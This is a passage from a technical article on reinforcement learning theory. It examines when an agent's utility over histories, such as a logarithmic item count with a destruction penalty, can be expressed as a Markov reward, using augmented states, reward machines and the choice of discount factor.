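A modeller who skipped the check could easily miss the problem. Bowling and colleagues give a fast algorithm that computes rewards and discounts from preferences over very short histories, in which a transition occurs once or twice. The algorithm assumes that the preferences satisfy all five axioms. For the collector, the same calculation gives a reward of 0.693 and a discount of 0.585, and the resulting return matches the utility exactly for one item and for two. For ten items, however, the return is 1.662 and the utility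 is 2.398. The return stays below 1.671 however many items the collector gathers, while the logarithmic utility passes that level at the fifth item.

### The penalty alone passes

Now ignore the items and let u = −5D. Let w be a round that the collector survives, and let h be a history that ends in destruction. Surviving a round has no value in itself, so r(w) = 0. Destruction costs 5 whether or not w comes first, so the test gives

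−5 = 0 + γ(w) · (−5)

The discount on every such waiting step must therefore be 1. With that discount and a reward of −5 for the transition to the destroyed state, the utility passes the test. The discount on that transition can be anything, because the value after it is zero.

A discount of 1 works in an episode that is sure to end, and the penalty is then an undiscounted reward. The utility N − 5D would also pass the test with γ = 1, so only the logarithm makes the collector's utility fail in an undiscounted episode.

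### A logarithm that passes

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, studied a gambler who bets a share of his capital on each of a series of events. A bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by some factor. Let u be the logarithm of final wealth divided by starting wealth. Putting one more bet in front of a history multiplies the final ratio by that bet's growth factor, so

u(t·h) = ln(growth factor of t) + u(h)

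This passes the test with γ = 1, and the reward for each bet is the logarithm of its growth factor.

Suppose each bet pays even money and wins 60% of the time. A gambler who stakes 20% of his wealth gets a reward of ln 1.2 = 0.182 for a win and ln 0.8 = −0.223 for a loss. The average is 0.020 per bet, the highest of any stake. The reward doesn't depend on how rich the gambler is, so 20% is the best stake in every round, and the state doesn't need to record his wealth.

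Kelly used the logarithm because it adds up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers determines the long-run growth rate. He didn't assume that money has logarithmic value to the gambler.

Each new item adds 1 to the collector's 1 + N, so the growth factor falls from 2 for the first item to 1.5 for the second and 1.33 for the third. A gambler who always stakes ten dollars has the same problem, because his growth factor depends on how much he already has. Whether a logarithmic utility passes the test therefore depends on whether each transition determines its own growth factor.

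### Exponential utility

A utility can also have diminishing returns in a plain count and still pass. Let u = 1 − exp(−aN), where a is a positive constant and N is an undiscounted total. If the first transition yields x items and the rest of the history yields N, then

1 − exp(−a(x + N)) = [1 − exp(−ax)] + exp(−ax) · [1 − exp(−aN)]

The reward is r(t) = 1 − exp(−ax), and the discount is γ(t) = exp(−ax). A transition that yields nothing has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. The discount depends only on what the agent gains, not on elapsed time.

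With a = 0.1 and one item per transition, each reward is 0.095 and each discount is 0.905. Three items give 0.095 × (1 + 0.905 + 0.819) = 0.259, which equals 1 − exp(−0.3) up to rounding. If every transition yields exactly one item, the utility is an ordinary discounted sum with a constant γ.

For an agent that gathers items one at a time, it is easy to find every function of the count that passes. The test requires u(n + 1) = r + γ · u(n), and therefore

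u(n) = r · (1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹)

With γ = 1, the discounted sum is r · n, which is linear. With γ strictly between 0 and 1, it is an exponential utility that levels off at r/(1 − γ), and with γ = 0 only the first item counts. A utility with diminishing returns that passes the test must therefore have a ceiling. The logarithm has diminishing returns and no ceiling, so no choice of r and γ can reproduce it. If a ceiling is acceptable, an exponential could replace the logarithm and keep the original states, but the agent would have different preferences.

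### Skalse and Abate's theorem

Skalse and Abate prove a result that seems to rule out the exponential as well. Their Theorem 2 concerns two Markov rewards, R₁ and R₂, on the same states and actions and with the same fixed discount factor γ, which is at least 0.5 and below 1. Let G₁ and G₂ be the two returns. If they rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then

G₁ = a + b · G₂, with b > 0

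So a Markov reward can express an order-preserving transformation of a return only if the transformation just changes the return's scale and zero point. By Corollary 8, no Markov reward R₂ satisfies G₂ = ln G₁ on every infinite sequence unless R₁ makes all policies tie. Other corollaries rule out the exponential, power and quadratic functions that economists use to model aversion to risk.

The proof treats the return as a linear function of the discounted number of times each transition occurs. In sequences that use only two transitions, the discounted count of the first one is a sum of selected terms from 1, γ, γ², and so on. If γ = 0.5, choosing the terms is like writing a number in binary, so the count can take any value from 0 to 2. A larger γ also leaves no gaps. G₁ and G₂ must tie on the same sequences, and these continuous ranges contain enough ties to force the two linear functions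 to agree up to scale and a constant. A γ below 0.5 leaves gaps. With γ = 0.4, the count is at least 1 if it includes the first term and at most 0.667 if it doesn't.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs the bound on γ. The following example shows that it needs some bound. There is one state with three actions, and γ = 0.2. The rewards for the three actions are 0, 1 and 2 under R₁, and 0, 1 and 2.1 under R₂. Under either reward, the better of two sequences is the one with the higher reward at the first step where they differ, because the difference at that step is at least 1 and all later steps together can change the comparison by at most 0.525. The two returns therefore rank all sequences identically. But repeating each action forever gives returns of 0, 1.25 and 2.5 under R₁, and 0, 1.25 and 2.625 under R₂, and no combination of rescaling and shifting turns one list into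 the other.

The logarithm fails the recursion test at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, whether or not Theorem 2 applies. When a transition with reward r precedes a sequence with return g, the test requires ln(r + γg) − γ · ln g to be the same for every possible g. This expression has at most one turning point as g varies, so it takes any value at most twice. A reward that isn't constant produces infinitely many different returns, so the expression can't be the same for all of them.

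The exponential utility above doesn't contradict Theorem 2, because the theorem requires both returns to use the same fixed γ below 1. N is an undiscounted total, and the sum that reproduces 1 − exp(−aN) uses discounts of exp(−ax). The construction fails if the quantity inside the exponential is a discounted return G. Adding a transition with reward x at the start changes G to x + γG, so the new utility contains exp(−aγG) where the test requires exp(−aG). Since exp(−aγG) is not a linear function of exp(−aG), even a transition-dependent discount can't make the utility pass the test.

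For the same reason, Theorem 2 doesn't formally cover the collector, whose N is undiscounted and whose episodes end. The conclusion that ln(1 + N) fails depends on the recursion test instead.

The theorem also covers all infinite sequences of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. Skalse and Abate point out an exception when only possible sequences count. If the environment is a tree, so that only one path leads to each state, and the agent stays at the end of a branch forever with no further reward, then G₂ can be any function of G₁. Each state in a tree determines the whole path to it, so a designer can work out what the final return should be and add whatever is missing as reward on the last step.

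They reply with their objection to any reward tailored to one known environment. That objection is weaker against a state that includes a running count, because an agent can count its items in any environment without knowing the transition probabilities.

### Discounts above 1

Two earlier papers arrive at the same recursion from different axioms. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, begins with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. There are three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path forever has utility 100, staying on the middle path 0, and staying on the high path 50. Four other plans also have utilities:

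| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Start on the middle path and jump to the low path at once | 80 |
| Stay on the middle path for one step, then jump | 70 |
| Start on the high path and jump down at each of the first two steps | 70 |
| Stay on the high path for one step, then make the two jumps | 60 |

These utilities don't look irrational, but no fixed γ below 1 fits them. The first two plans imply that a step on the middle path has a reward of 70 − 80γ, and the last two imply that a step on the high path has a reward of 60 − 70γ. The middle step's reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, which is positive for every γ below 1, so staying in the middle forever must be better than staying high forever. The stated utilities rank staying high above staying in the middle. With γ = 0.9, the MDP gives −20 for the middle path and −30 for the high path, but their stated utilities are 0 and 50.

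A discount that depends on the state and action solves the problem. Pitis uses 0.5 for staying high, 0.875 for staying in the middle and 0.9 for everything else, and with suitable rewards these discounts reproduce every utility. The cliff example therefore passes the recursion test even though a constant discount can't represent it, whereas the logarithm of a count can't be represented with either kind of discount.

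Pitis applies the axioms to pairs of a starting state and a policy. Four of the seven are a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The other three are:

- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two policies that lead to identical behaviour from a state are equally good there.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks plans for the next step in the same way before and after it takes the current action.
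- Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps and then switching to another becomes as good as never switching, as n grows.

Another background assumption, Markov preference, is that the ranking of future policies doesn't depend on the time or on the earlier history. Together these conditions yield a reward and a positive discount for each state and action. A discount may exceed 1 as long as the distant future's contribution to the value shrinks toward zero. For example, an agent trying to stay on the high path might slip to the middle half the time and then jump to the low path, which is worth 80 from the middle. If each attempt has a reward of 25 and a discount of 1.2, the value X of always trying to stay high satisfies X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80), so X = 182.5. The value is finite because the agent slips often enough that each further attempt counts only 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 times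 as much as the one before.

Pitis also shows that, for any fixed γ below 1, some ordinary MDP has the same optimal values as the true utility. However, constructing its rewards requires already knowing those optimal values, and the MDP may still rank suboptimal policies wrongly, as it does in the cliff example.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) adds only one axiom, memorylessness, to the usual four. It requires that if two lotteries over futures start from the same state, adding the same past before both never changes which is better. Together, the five axioms again give each transition a reward and a positive multiplier, with no upper limit on the multiplier. A stronger axiom, additivity, makes every multiplier 1, so the utility is a plain sum of rewards. The strongest axiom, path-obliviousness, applies when only the start and end states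 matter, as in chess but not in gymnastics. The utility is then φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ of the state. Logarithmic wealth is an example if the state records the gambler's wealth, with φ = ln(wealth).

| Addition to the four conditions | Allowed discounts |
|---|---|
| Temporal γ-indifference (Bowling and colleagues) | 0 to 1 |
| Memorylessness (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh) | Any positive number |
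| Markov preference and three axioms (Pitis) | Any positive number, if the distant future fades |
| Additivity (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh) | Exactly 1 |

Bowling and colleagues' axiom becomes equivalent to memorylessness if the discount can be any positive number. Their Theorem 6.1 also allows a discount of zero, and then the equivalence fails. Suppose an agent has utility 1 if it has at least one item and 0 otherwise. This utility passes the recursion test, with a discount of 0 after the first item. But once the agent has an item, it is indifferent between futures that it used to rank, which violates memorylessness. The proof assumes a positive discount, although the theorem's statement does not.

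### Whether the collector is irrational

The collector satisfies completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity because it maximises the expected value of a single number assigned to each history. It violates memorylessness and temporal γ-indifference. We can see the violation in a choice between three items for certain and a fair coin flip between none and eight.

| Items already collected | Three for certain | Coin flip |
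|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 1.099 |
| 3 | 1.946 | 1.936 |
| 4 | 2.079 | 2.087 |

The collector takes the guaranteed three when it has up to three items, but prefers the coin flip when it has four or more. An exponential agent never switches like this, because earlier items multiply the differences between all its possible futures by the same number.

A state can contain everything needed to predict the future without containing everything needed to compare futures. The count doesn't help to predict the collector's next state, but it affects what another item is worth, just as a tenth copy of a book is worth less to someone who already owns nine. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by analogy with prediction, arguing that if the current state is enough to predict the future, it seems reasonable that it should also be enough to compare futures. This analogy is a better reason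 to choose a state that serves both purposes than to ignore the count.

The collector keeps to its own plans, and abandoning them would be a more serious fault. Bowling and colleagues propose a further axiom, sequential consistency, which requires an agent's preferences after a given history to match what it would have planned for that history in advance. People violate this axiom if they prefer $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but take the $100 once the hundred days have passed. The collector satisfies it. At the start it can plan to take the certain three if it has fewer than four items by then and the coin flip otherwise, and it will still agree with that plan when the time comes, as long as it remembers the count.

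The collector's preferences are therefore rational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard and consistent over time, but they are not additive on the three original states. Other forms of risk aversion are harder to defend. Bowling and colleagues discuss an agent that maximises its average return minus a penalty for variance. They attribute its lack of a Markov reward to a violation of the fifth axiom and suggest enriching the state. With a richer state, a reward can make the best policy in their example optimal, but the objective also violates independence. If the penalty is four times the variance, a certain return of 0 scores 0, a certain return of 1 scores 1, and a fair coin flip between them scores 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5. The flip scores below both of its outcomes, and no reward can reproduce that ranking, however much of the past the state records.

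For an agent like the collector, Pitis describes how to build a state on which Markov preference holds. Two histories belong to the same group if they end in the same state and the agent would rank all future policies identically after either. Each group becomes a new state. In general, this can produce infinitely many states, even uncountably many. While the collector is active, there is one group for each number of items.

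## Rewarding increments with a counter in the state

The collector's utility has no Markov reward on its three original states, but it has a simple one once the state includes the number of items. The method behind this works for any utility over finite histories. After each step, the agent receives the amount by which that step changed its utility. Bowling and colleagues write this increment reward as

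r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

where h is the history so far and h·t is h followed by the latest transition t. (The recursion test put t in front of the history, but here it goes at the end.) Over three transitions, the rewards add up to

[u(t₁) − u(empty)] + [u(t₁·t₂) − u(t₁)] + [u(t₁·t₂·t₃) − u(t₁·t₂)]

The intermediate utilities cancel, so the sum is u(t₁·t₂·t₃) − u(empty), which is the utility of the whole history minus a constant. This cancellation requires γ = 1, which we assume throughout this section; a smaller γ requires different rewards. The argument doesn't assume temporal γ-indifference, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions are enough.

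### Goals that only a finished history can satisfy

The formula needs a utility for every unfinished history. The collector has one, because we can compute ln(1+N) − 5D after any round. A chess player who cares only about the result has no obvious utility for a half-played game.

Stuart Armstrong's 2018 LessWrong post *utility versus reward function partial equivalence* fills this gap with a reference policy, which can be any policy. The score of an unfinished history is the expected final utility if the agent follows the reference policy from then on, and the reward for a step is the change in this score. Armstrong proves that if the number of steps is fixed in advance, the expected future reward and the expected utility differ only by an amount that the agent's later choices can't affect, so maximising one maximises the other. The sum of any rewards over a history is also a utility, so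 reward functions and utility functions are equivalent over finite horizons.

The reference policy affects the rewards but not which policy is best. If the collector's reference policy is "gather once, then stop", its expected utility at the start is 0.643. Surviving the first round raises the score to 0.693, so the reward is 0.05. Destruction in that round lowers the score to −4.307, so the reward is −4.95. Stopping at once has a reward of −0.643. Every history's total reward is its utility minus 0.643, so comparisons between histories don't change.

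These rewards depend on the 1% hazard, so a designer would have to recalculate them if the hazard changed. Armstrong warns more generally that the equivalence requires an agent that calculates every expectation exactly. Using "stop now" as the reference policy avoids this problem for the collector, because an active collector's score is then ln(1+N) and the rewards are Bowling and colleagues' increments, which involve no probabilities.

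The construction can fail for infinite histories. In Armstrong's example, an agent has utility 1 if it chooses action A forever and 0 if it ever chooses B. If the reference policy always chooses B, the score after any finite history is 0, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to choose A. A reference policy that always chooses A solves this particular case, because the agent then loses 1 the first time it chooses B.

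But no rewards can add up to a utility that is 1 if the agent chooses A infinitely often and 0 otherwise, even if the rewards depend on the entire history. If some did, choosing A for long enough would bring the running total above 2/3, because choosing A forever would bring it to 1. Choosing B for long enough would then bring the total below 1/3. An agent that kept alternating in this way would choose A infinitely often, yet its total would never converge. The construction does work for infinite histories if later actions matter less and less to the utility. The collector's histories are finite with probability 1, because it eventually stops or meets destruction.

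### The collector's rewards

The collector's augmented state consists of its status (active, stopped or destroyed) and N. Gathering adds 1 to N. The rewards are

- ln(N+2) − ln(N+1), or ln((N+2)/(N+1)), for gathering an item and surviving
- ln((N+2)/(N+1)) − 5 for gathering an item in the fatal round
- 0 for stopping.

N is the number of items before the round. In the following history, the collector survives three rounds and is destroyed in the fourth.

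| Round | N before | Reward | Total reward | Utility so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | ln 2 = 0.693 | 0.693 | ln 2 = 0.693 |
| 2 | 1 | ln(3/2) = 0.405 | 1.099 | ln 3 = 1.099 |
| 3 | 2 | ln(4/3) = 0.288 | 1.386 | ln 4 = 1.386 |
| 4 | 3 | ln(5/4) − 5 = −4.777 | −3.391 | ln 5 − 5 = −3.391 |

With N in the state, going from two items to three and going from three to four are different transitions, so each can have its own fixed reward. The reward is Markov on the augmented state but not on the original one. In Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's terms, the utility is now path-oblivious, because it depends only on where a history starts and ends.

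The larger state also makes "gather ten times, then stop" a possible policy: gather if N is below 10. Its expected utility is 1.86.

### Whether memory rescues the reward hypothesis

Any goal over finite histories that meets the four conditions can be written as a sum of Markov rewards if the state contains enough memory. A defender of the reward hypothesis can take this as vindication, because the modeller has to choose a state that contains the relevant facts about the past anyway, and N is one of those facts for the collector.

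Bowling and colleagues consider the hypothesis trivial in this form. They also point out that the increment reward generally requires a complete record of the history, so an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to compute it.

*ACI#8*, a forum post in a series on the theory of Algorithmic Common Intelligence, argues that memory also makes the value function useless. Its example is diminishing returns, where a third apple within an hour is less satisfying than the first. One could add the past to the state, but the more a state contains, the less often it recurs. An agent that remembers everything is never in the same state twice, so it can't estimate a state's value by averaging the results of earlier visits.

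This is a good objection to storing the whole history but a weak one to storing a count. The collector reaches N = 3 in every episode where it survives three rounds, so it can gather plenty of experience of that state. The argument also assumes that the agent estimates the value of each state separately. A learner that generalises could use its experience with 40 items to estimate the value of having 41. The post itself mentions that hunger can measure how much an apple is worth, and hunger is a short summary of recent meals.

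The objection is also weaker for idealised agents such as AIXI, whose policies already depend on the whole history. Wyeth and Hutter define the utility directly on histories, so they never need to convert it into a reward. For agents with limited memory and experience, whether a goal can be used as a reward depends mainly on how much of the past the state must record. Satisfying the hypothesis requires recording very little for the collector's goal but a great deal for some others.

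### When a short summary is enough

A summary of the past is sufficient if the agent can update it using only the latest transition, and if the utility of a history can be computed from the summary and the current state. The increment reward is then the change in that utility.

| What the utility depends on | What the state must add |
|---|---|
| Total weight of the finds | The total so far |
| The heaviest find | The maximum so far |
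| Average weight of the finds | The total and the number of finds |
| Whether the agent has visited all ten rooms | Ten yes-or-no flags, with 1,024 combinations |
| Number of different species found | The set of species found so far |
| Whether the agent returned by exactly the path it took out | The whole outward path |

The species example shows that a utility can depend on one number and still need a much longer summary. We can't tell from a count of six species whether the beetle in front of the agent is a seventh. With 30 possible species, the state needs a flag for each, and the flags have more than a billion combinations. In the last example, the summary grows with the length of the journey.

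Sometimes the original state already contains the summary. *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Bäuerle and Rieder, 2014) considers a gambler who wants to maximise the expected logarithm of final capital. The gambler's current capital includes all past gains and losses, so the state needs no separate total. If an even-money bet wins with probability p above one half, the best stake is a fraction 2p − 1 of current capital, which agrees with the 20% found earlier for p = 0.6.

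Bäuerle and Rieder trace the general idea to papers by Kreps from 1977, which used a "summary space" for utilities that depend on the complete history. Their own method covers any continuous increasing function U of a total. In the undiscounted case, they add the running total y to the state, give no reward at each step, and give U(y) at the end. This final reward gives the same expected utility as the increments, but the increments give a learning agent earlier feedback on how useful each step was.

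For an exponential utility, they show that y is unnecessary, which agrees with the recursion test.

### The logarithm of a discounted total

The collector's N is a plain count. Suppose instead that an item counts for 1 in the first round, 0.5 in the second, 0.25 in the third, and so on, and that the utility is the logarithm of one plus this discounted total. The state must then include more than the total so far.

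Two agents each found one item in the first round, so each has a total of 1. One is about to act in the second round. The other found nothing in the second round and is about to act in the third. Each has one last choice, between three items for certain and a fair coin flip between none and eight.

| Weight of the next items | Three for certain | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ln 3.5 = 1.253 | (ln 2 + ln 6)/2 = 1.242 |
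| 0.25 | ln 2.75 = 1.012 | (ln 2 + ln 4)/2 = 1.040 |

The first agent should take the three items and the second should take the coin flip, although their totals are equal. Bäuerle and Rieder therefore add a second number to the state, the current discount weight z. If the next step yields x items, the updates are

y′ = y + z·x and z′ = γ·z

starting from y = 0 and z = 1. Their main results concern minimising costs, but they note that the same method works for maximising rewards.

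For a logarithm, the two numbers can be combined into one. Let G be the discounted total of the items still to come, with a weight of 1 on the next step. The final utility is

ln(1 + y + z·G) = ln z + ln((1 + y)/z + G)

The agent's choice can't change ln z, so y and z affect its decision only through (1 + y)/z. This ratio is 4 for the first agent and 8 for the second, so in this last choice they behave like undiscounted collectors with three and seven items. In the previous section, the collector with three items took the three additional items, and the collector with seven took the coin flip. Discounting makes an agent act as if it were richer, because its past gains become larger relative to anything it can still gain.

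Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, use this kind of single number, which they call stock. If c is the stock, it changes at each step to

c′ = (c + x)/γ

With γ = 0.5 and a starting stock of 1, finding one item gives (1 + 1)/0.5 = 4, and finding nothing in the next round gives 4/0.5 = 8. The increment reward, ln((c + x)/c), also depends only on the current stock c and the number of items found x. Ávila Pires and colleagues use stock to avoid policies that depend on the whole history, which can be intractable to learn. Stock is sufficient only if the common factor γᵗ doesn't affect the agent's choices, which is true for logarithmic and power utilities but not for every utility.

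For an exponential utility of a discounted total, the state needs to include z but not y. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) retells an example from 1976 in which an agent chooses between two gambles in every second period, with γ = 0.5. The first pays 0 or 4 with equal probability, for an average of 2. The second pays 1 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1, for an average of 1.4. The agent is risk-averse because it maximises the expected value of −exp(−total). It should take the second, safer gamble at its first choice and the other gamble at every later choice, because the stakes shrink and risk matters less. The agent therefore acts differently in the same original state at different times, but once z is added to the state, it follows one fixed rule, which is to take the safer gamble only when z is above 0.456.

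### Reward machines and counting automata

Researchers have several notations for adding this kind of memory to a reward. The best known is the reward machine, a diagram with a finite number of nodes. The designer names some events, such as "found an item", and each event moves the machine from one node to another. The current node determines which reward function applies. The agent observes an augmented state, made up of the environment's state and the current node.

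A reward machine for a collector that can gather at most 100 items needs a node for each count from 0 to 100. A machine with a finite number of nodes can't count without limit. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to the machine that each event can raise or lower. In the paper's example, the letter A appears on a grid a random number of times, and the agent must then visit B once and C exactly as many times as it saw A. The machine adds 1 to its counter for each A, subtracts 1 for each C, and gives a reward of 1 when the counter returns to zero. A machine with two counters can simulate any computer program. If episodes have a maximum length, the counters have a maximum too, so the augmented state space is finite whenever the original one is.

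Although a counting automaton can simulate any program, it doesn't suit the collector. Its transitions and rewards can depend on whether a counter is zero, but not on whether it is 3 or 4. Because it has finitely many nodes, inputs and zero tests, it can give only finitely many different rewards on the collector's three original states, and an unlimited collector needs a different reward for every count. The ability to simulate any program determines which histories the automaton can distinguish, not which rewards it can give. With a limit of 100 items, the automaton can use one node per count, but it is then an ordinary reward machine.

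Counters can make learning much less efficient, so *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a more efficient extension that gives the machine a single stack. The machine removes the most recent entry first, which suits tasks such as retracing a path in reverse. A policy can also be more compact if it looks at only the top few entries.

The collector is easier to represent with the system in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025). Engineers use the Runtime Monitoring Language to check whether a running program follows its specification. A monitor reads each event and updates its record of what the specification still requires, which can include stored numbers. The reward can be any function of the monitor's state, so a monitor that stores the new count n could give a reward of ln((n+1)/n) for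 each item.

Donnelly and colleagues compare the notations on a task in which the agent must go to C if it saw the letter A fewer than M times, and to D otherwise. Reward machines and counting automata need branches in proportion to M. The monitor compares the stored count with M directly, so its specification stays the same length.

They also ran a learning experiment in which the letter A displays a number from 1 to 10 and the agent must later visit D that many times. The monitor-based agent learned the task for every number, while the counting automata failed above 3. The experimenters had built those automata to recognise numbers only up to 3, so the result shows that the monitor is easier to specify but is little evidence of which approach learns better. On numbers both could handle, the monitor-based agent learned faster than a counting automaton with ordinary Q-learning and more slowly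 than one that also learned from imagined counter values.

None of these notations reduces the required memory. A monitor with an unlimited counter has infinitely many states, so the usual guarantees for learning with a table of values no longer apply.

### Three ways to get it wrong

The easiest mistake is to reward the agent with ln(1+N) after every round instead of the change in ln(1+N). Three items then earn 0.693 + 1.099 + 1.386 = 3.178, although their utility is 1.386. The tenth item earns 2.398, more than any before it, so returns increase instead of diminishing. The expected penalty of 0.05 per round is never large enough to make this agent stop, so it gathers until it is destroyed. That policy has an expected utility of about −0.91. If the agent could also wait safely, it would collect a reward in each round for items it already had.

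Another mistake is to use the counter to compute the reward but leave it out of the agent's input. The rewards still add up correctly, so checking the totals won't reveal the problem. But the agent's only deterministic policies are again the two from the three-state model, stopping at once and gathering until destruction. A random policy with a 10% chance of stopping before each round does better, but its expected utility of 1.39 is still well below the 1.86 from gathering ten times.

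Donnelly and colleagues tested a similar omission. They trained agents for 1,000 episodes on their letter task, with the number fixed at 1. Agents that could observe the monitor's state learned to succeed every time. Agents trained with an earlier system, RMLGym, which hid that state, did not learn the task reliably. The new system also rewarded partial progress, but those rewards don't explain the difference, because its agents succeeded without them too. This is one small grid task, but the reason for the failure is general. Moving to C is right if the agent has already visited A and B and wrong otherwise, and the agent's position doesn't show whether it has visited them.

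The counter can also reset at the wrong time, for instance if a programmer splits a long episode into segments and restarts the counter with each one. If it resets after every ten items, the agent earns 10 · ln 11 = 23.98 for 100 items instead of ln 101 = 4.62. It earns at least ln(11/10) = 0.095 for each item, which is more than the expected penalty of 0.05, so this agent never stops either. If the counter instead fails to reset between episodes, an agent that starts a new episode with 50 items left on the counter earns only 0.019 for its first item, so it stops immediately.

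## Choosing the discount factor

The increment rewards add up to the collector's utility only if γ = 1. Learning algorithms often use a γ below 1, such as 0.99, and a modeller could easily give them the increments without changing anything else. The agent would then maximise a different quantity, which we can derive exactly.

### What discounted increments add up to

Let u₀ be the utility at the start, and let u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on be the utility after each step. The discounted sum of the increments is

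G = (u₁ − u₀) + γ(u₂ − u₁) + γ²(u₃ − u₂) + …

Every level after u₀ appears twice, first with a plus sign and then, one step later, with a minus sign. So u₁ has the factor 1 − γ, u₂ has γ − γ², and u₃ has γ² − γ³. Taking out 1 − γ gives

G = (1 − γ) · (u₁ + γu₂ + γ²u₃ + …) − u₀

If the episode ends, the utility stays at its final level in all later terms. For an endless history, the rearrangement also requires γᵗ · uₜ to approach zero. This holds for ln(1+N) if the agent can find only a limited number of items per step.

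The factors 1 − γ, (1 − γ)γ, (1 − γ)γ² and so on add up to 1. If a process has a chance 1 − γ of stopping after each step, these are the probabilities that it stops after the first step, the second, the third, and so on. G is therefore the expected utility at that random stopping time, minus the starting utility. The agent behaves as if its utility might freeze at the current level after any step.

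Suppose γ = 0.9 and the collector gathers twice, survives and stops. The discounted rewards sum to 0.693 + 0.9 × 0.405 = 1.058. The stopping-time calculation gives 0.1 × 0.693 + 0.9 × 1.099, which is also 1.058.

The difference matters when a better result takes longer. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an agent with no items can have three items now or five items 50 steps later, with no danger either way. The stated utility is higher for five items (ln 6 = 1.792) than for three (ln 4 = 1.386). But the chance of getting through 50 steps without a random stop is 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605, so the discounted value of the five items is 1.792 × 0.605 = 1.084, and the agent takes the three. The longest delay it would accept for five items is 25 steps.

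The simplest version of the collector does not have this problem. Its gain and its risk come in the same round, so discounting shrinks both by the same factor. A round's expected reward is ln((N+2)/(N+1)) − 0.05, which falls as N grows, and for every γ above 0 the collector should gather until this number turns negative. Discounting starts to distort the collector's choices when the collector can choose between a quick find and a slow one.

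### When the random stop is real

With ordinary rewards, a discounted decision process is well known to be equivalent to one that ends after a finite, random time (Shwartz, *Death and Discounting*, 2021). *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends this interpretation to a goal that isn't a sum of rewards, in which a robot must reach a target without ever entering a forbidden region. At each step, the episode ends with probability 1 − γ and the robot gets the outcome for its current state. Otherwise, the episode continues. The paper adds this discount because the standard method of repeatedly updating each state's value from the next state's value might not converge to a single answer without it.

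The random stop also adds a deadline to goals that have none. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) shows that discounting the goal of reaching a target before extinction means maximising the probability of reaching it before both extinction and a random deadline. Suppose a slow route takes 100 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, while a fast one takes 10 steps and succeeds 60% of the time. With γ = 0.99, the slow route has a discounted value of 0.9 × 0.366 = 0.329 and the fast one 0.6 × 0.904 = 0.543, so the agent takes the fast route even though its risk of extinction is 40% rather than 10%.

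Sometimes the chance of stopping is real. Suppose the collector's owner recalls it with probability 1% after each step, regardless of what it is doing, and keeps the items. If the transition probabilities don't include this recall, γ = 0.99 represents it exactly, and the agent is right to take three items now.

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that a constant γ may be inaccurate if the chance of ending depends on the state or the action. The collector's 1% hazard is an example, because it applies only when gathering. Setting γ = 0.99 to represent this hazard would be a mistake, because the transition probabilities already include it and a random stop leaves the utility at its current value without subtracting the penalty.

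When a designer wants γ to represent a real lifetime, it often has to be much closer to 1 than 0.99 is. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers an industrial process that a controller samples once an hour and that has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is about 175,000 steps, so γ has to be about 0.999998. With hourly steps, γ = 0.99 would mean an average lifetime of 100 hours, or about four days.

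Combining two discount factors doesn't solve the problem either. Shwartz shows that a weighted sum of several discounted costs generally represents a process with partial information, rather than one with several time scales. Suppose an agent rewarded with the increments maximises the average of its returns for γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. It behaves as if the chance of a random stop at each step were either 10% or 1% and it didn't know which. After 20 steps without a stop, the probability of the 10% rate has fallen from 50% to about 13%, so the agent should become more patient over time. The best action then depends on the time as well as on N.

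### Setting γ to 1

The simplest fix is to stop discounting by setting γ = 1. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives the usual conditions for this: there is a final state that the agent can't leave and in which it receives no reward, and every policy reaches this state with probability 1. The collector meets both conditions if we treat its stopped and destroyed states as one final state.

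*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers a more general setting, converting goals that aren't sums of rewards into ordinary rewards by adding information to the state. For simplicity, it also leaves out discounting and considers only processes that end.

According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the return at γ = 1 would be infinite if the task never ended. But if the rewards are increments in utility, the return can stay finite because, unlike a constant reward, the increments may become small or stop.

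Even then, an agent that can postpone the end may do so forever. Suppose the collector can also wait without risk or penalty. With γ = 1, waiting one round and then gathering is exactly as good as gathering now, so waiting ties with the best action in every round. An agent that breaks ties in favour of waiting will never gather anything. A deadline or a small penalty for waiting removes the tie. A γ below 1 also removes it, but brings back the preference for quick finds.

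### Dividing by the discount weight

If the algorithm insists on a γ below 1, we can cancel the discount in advance. The reward for the step after time t becomes

r = (uₜ₊₁ − uₜ) / γᵗ

The learner multiplies this by γᵗ, so the discounted sum is again the final utility minus the starting utility. That sum gives the correct choice between three items now and five items later for any γ above 0.

The reward now depends on t, so the state must track time. The basic collector finds exactly one item per round, so N equals the number of rounds so far and already serves as a clock. The state needs a separate clock only if the collector can wait or find nothing in a round.

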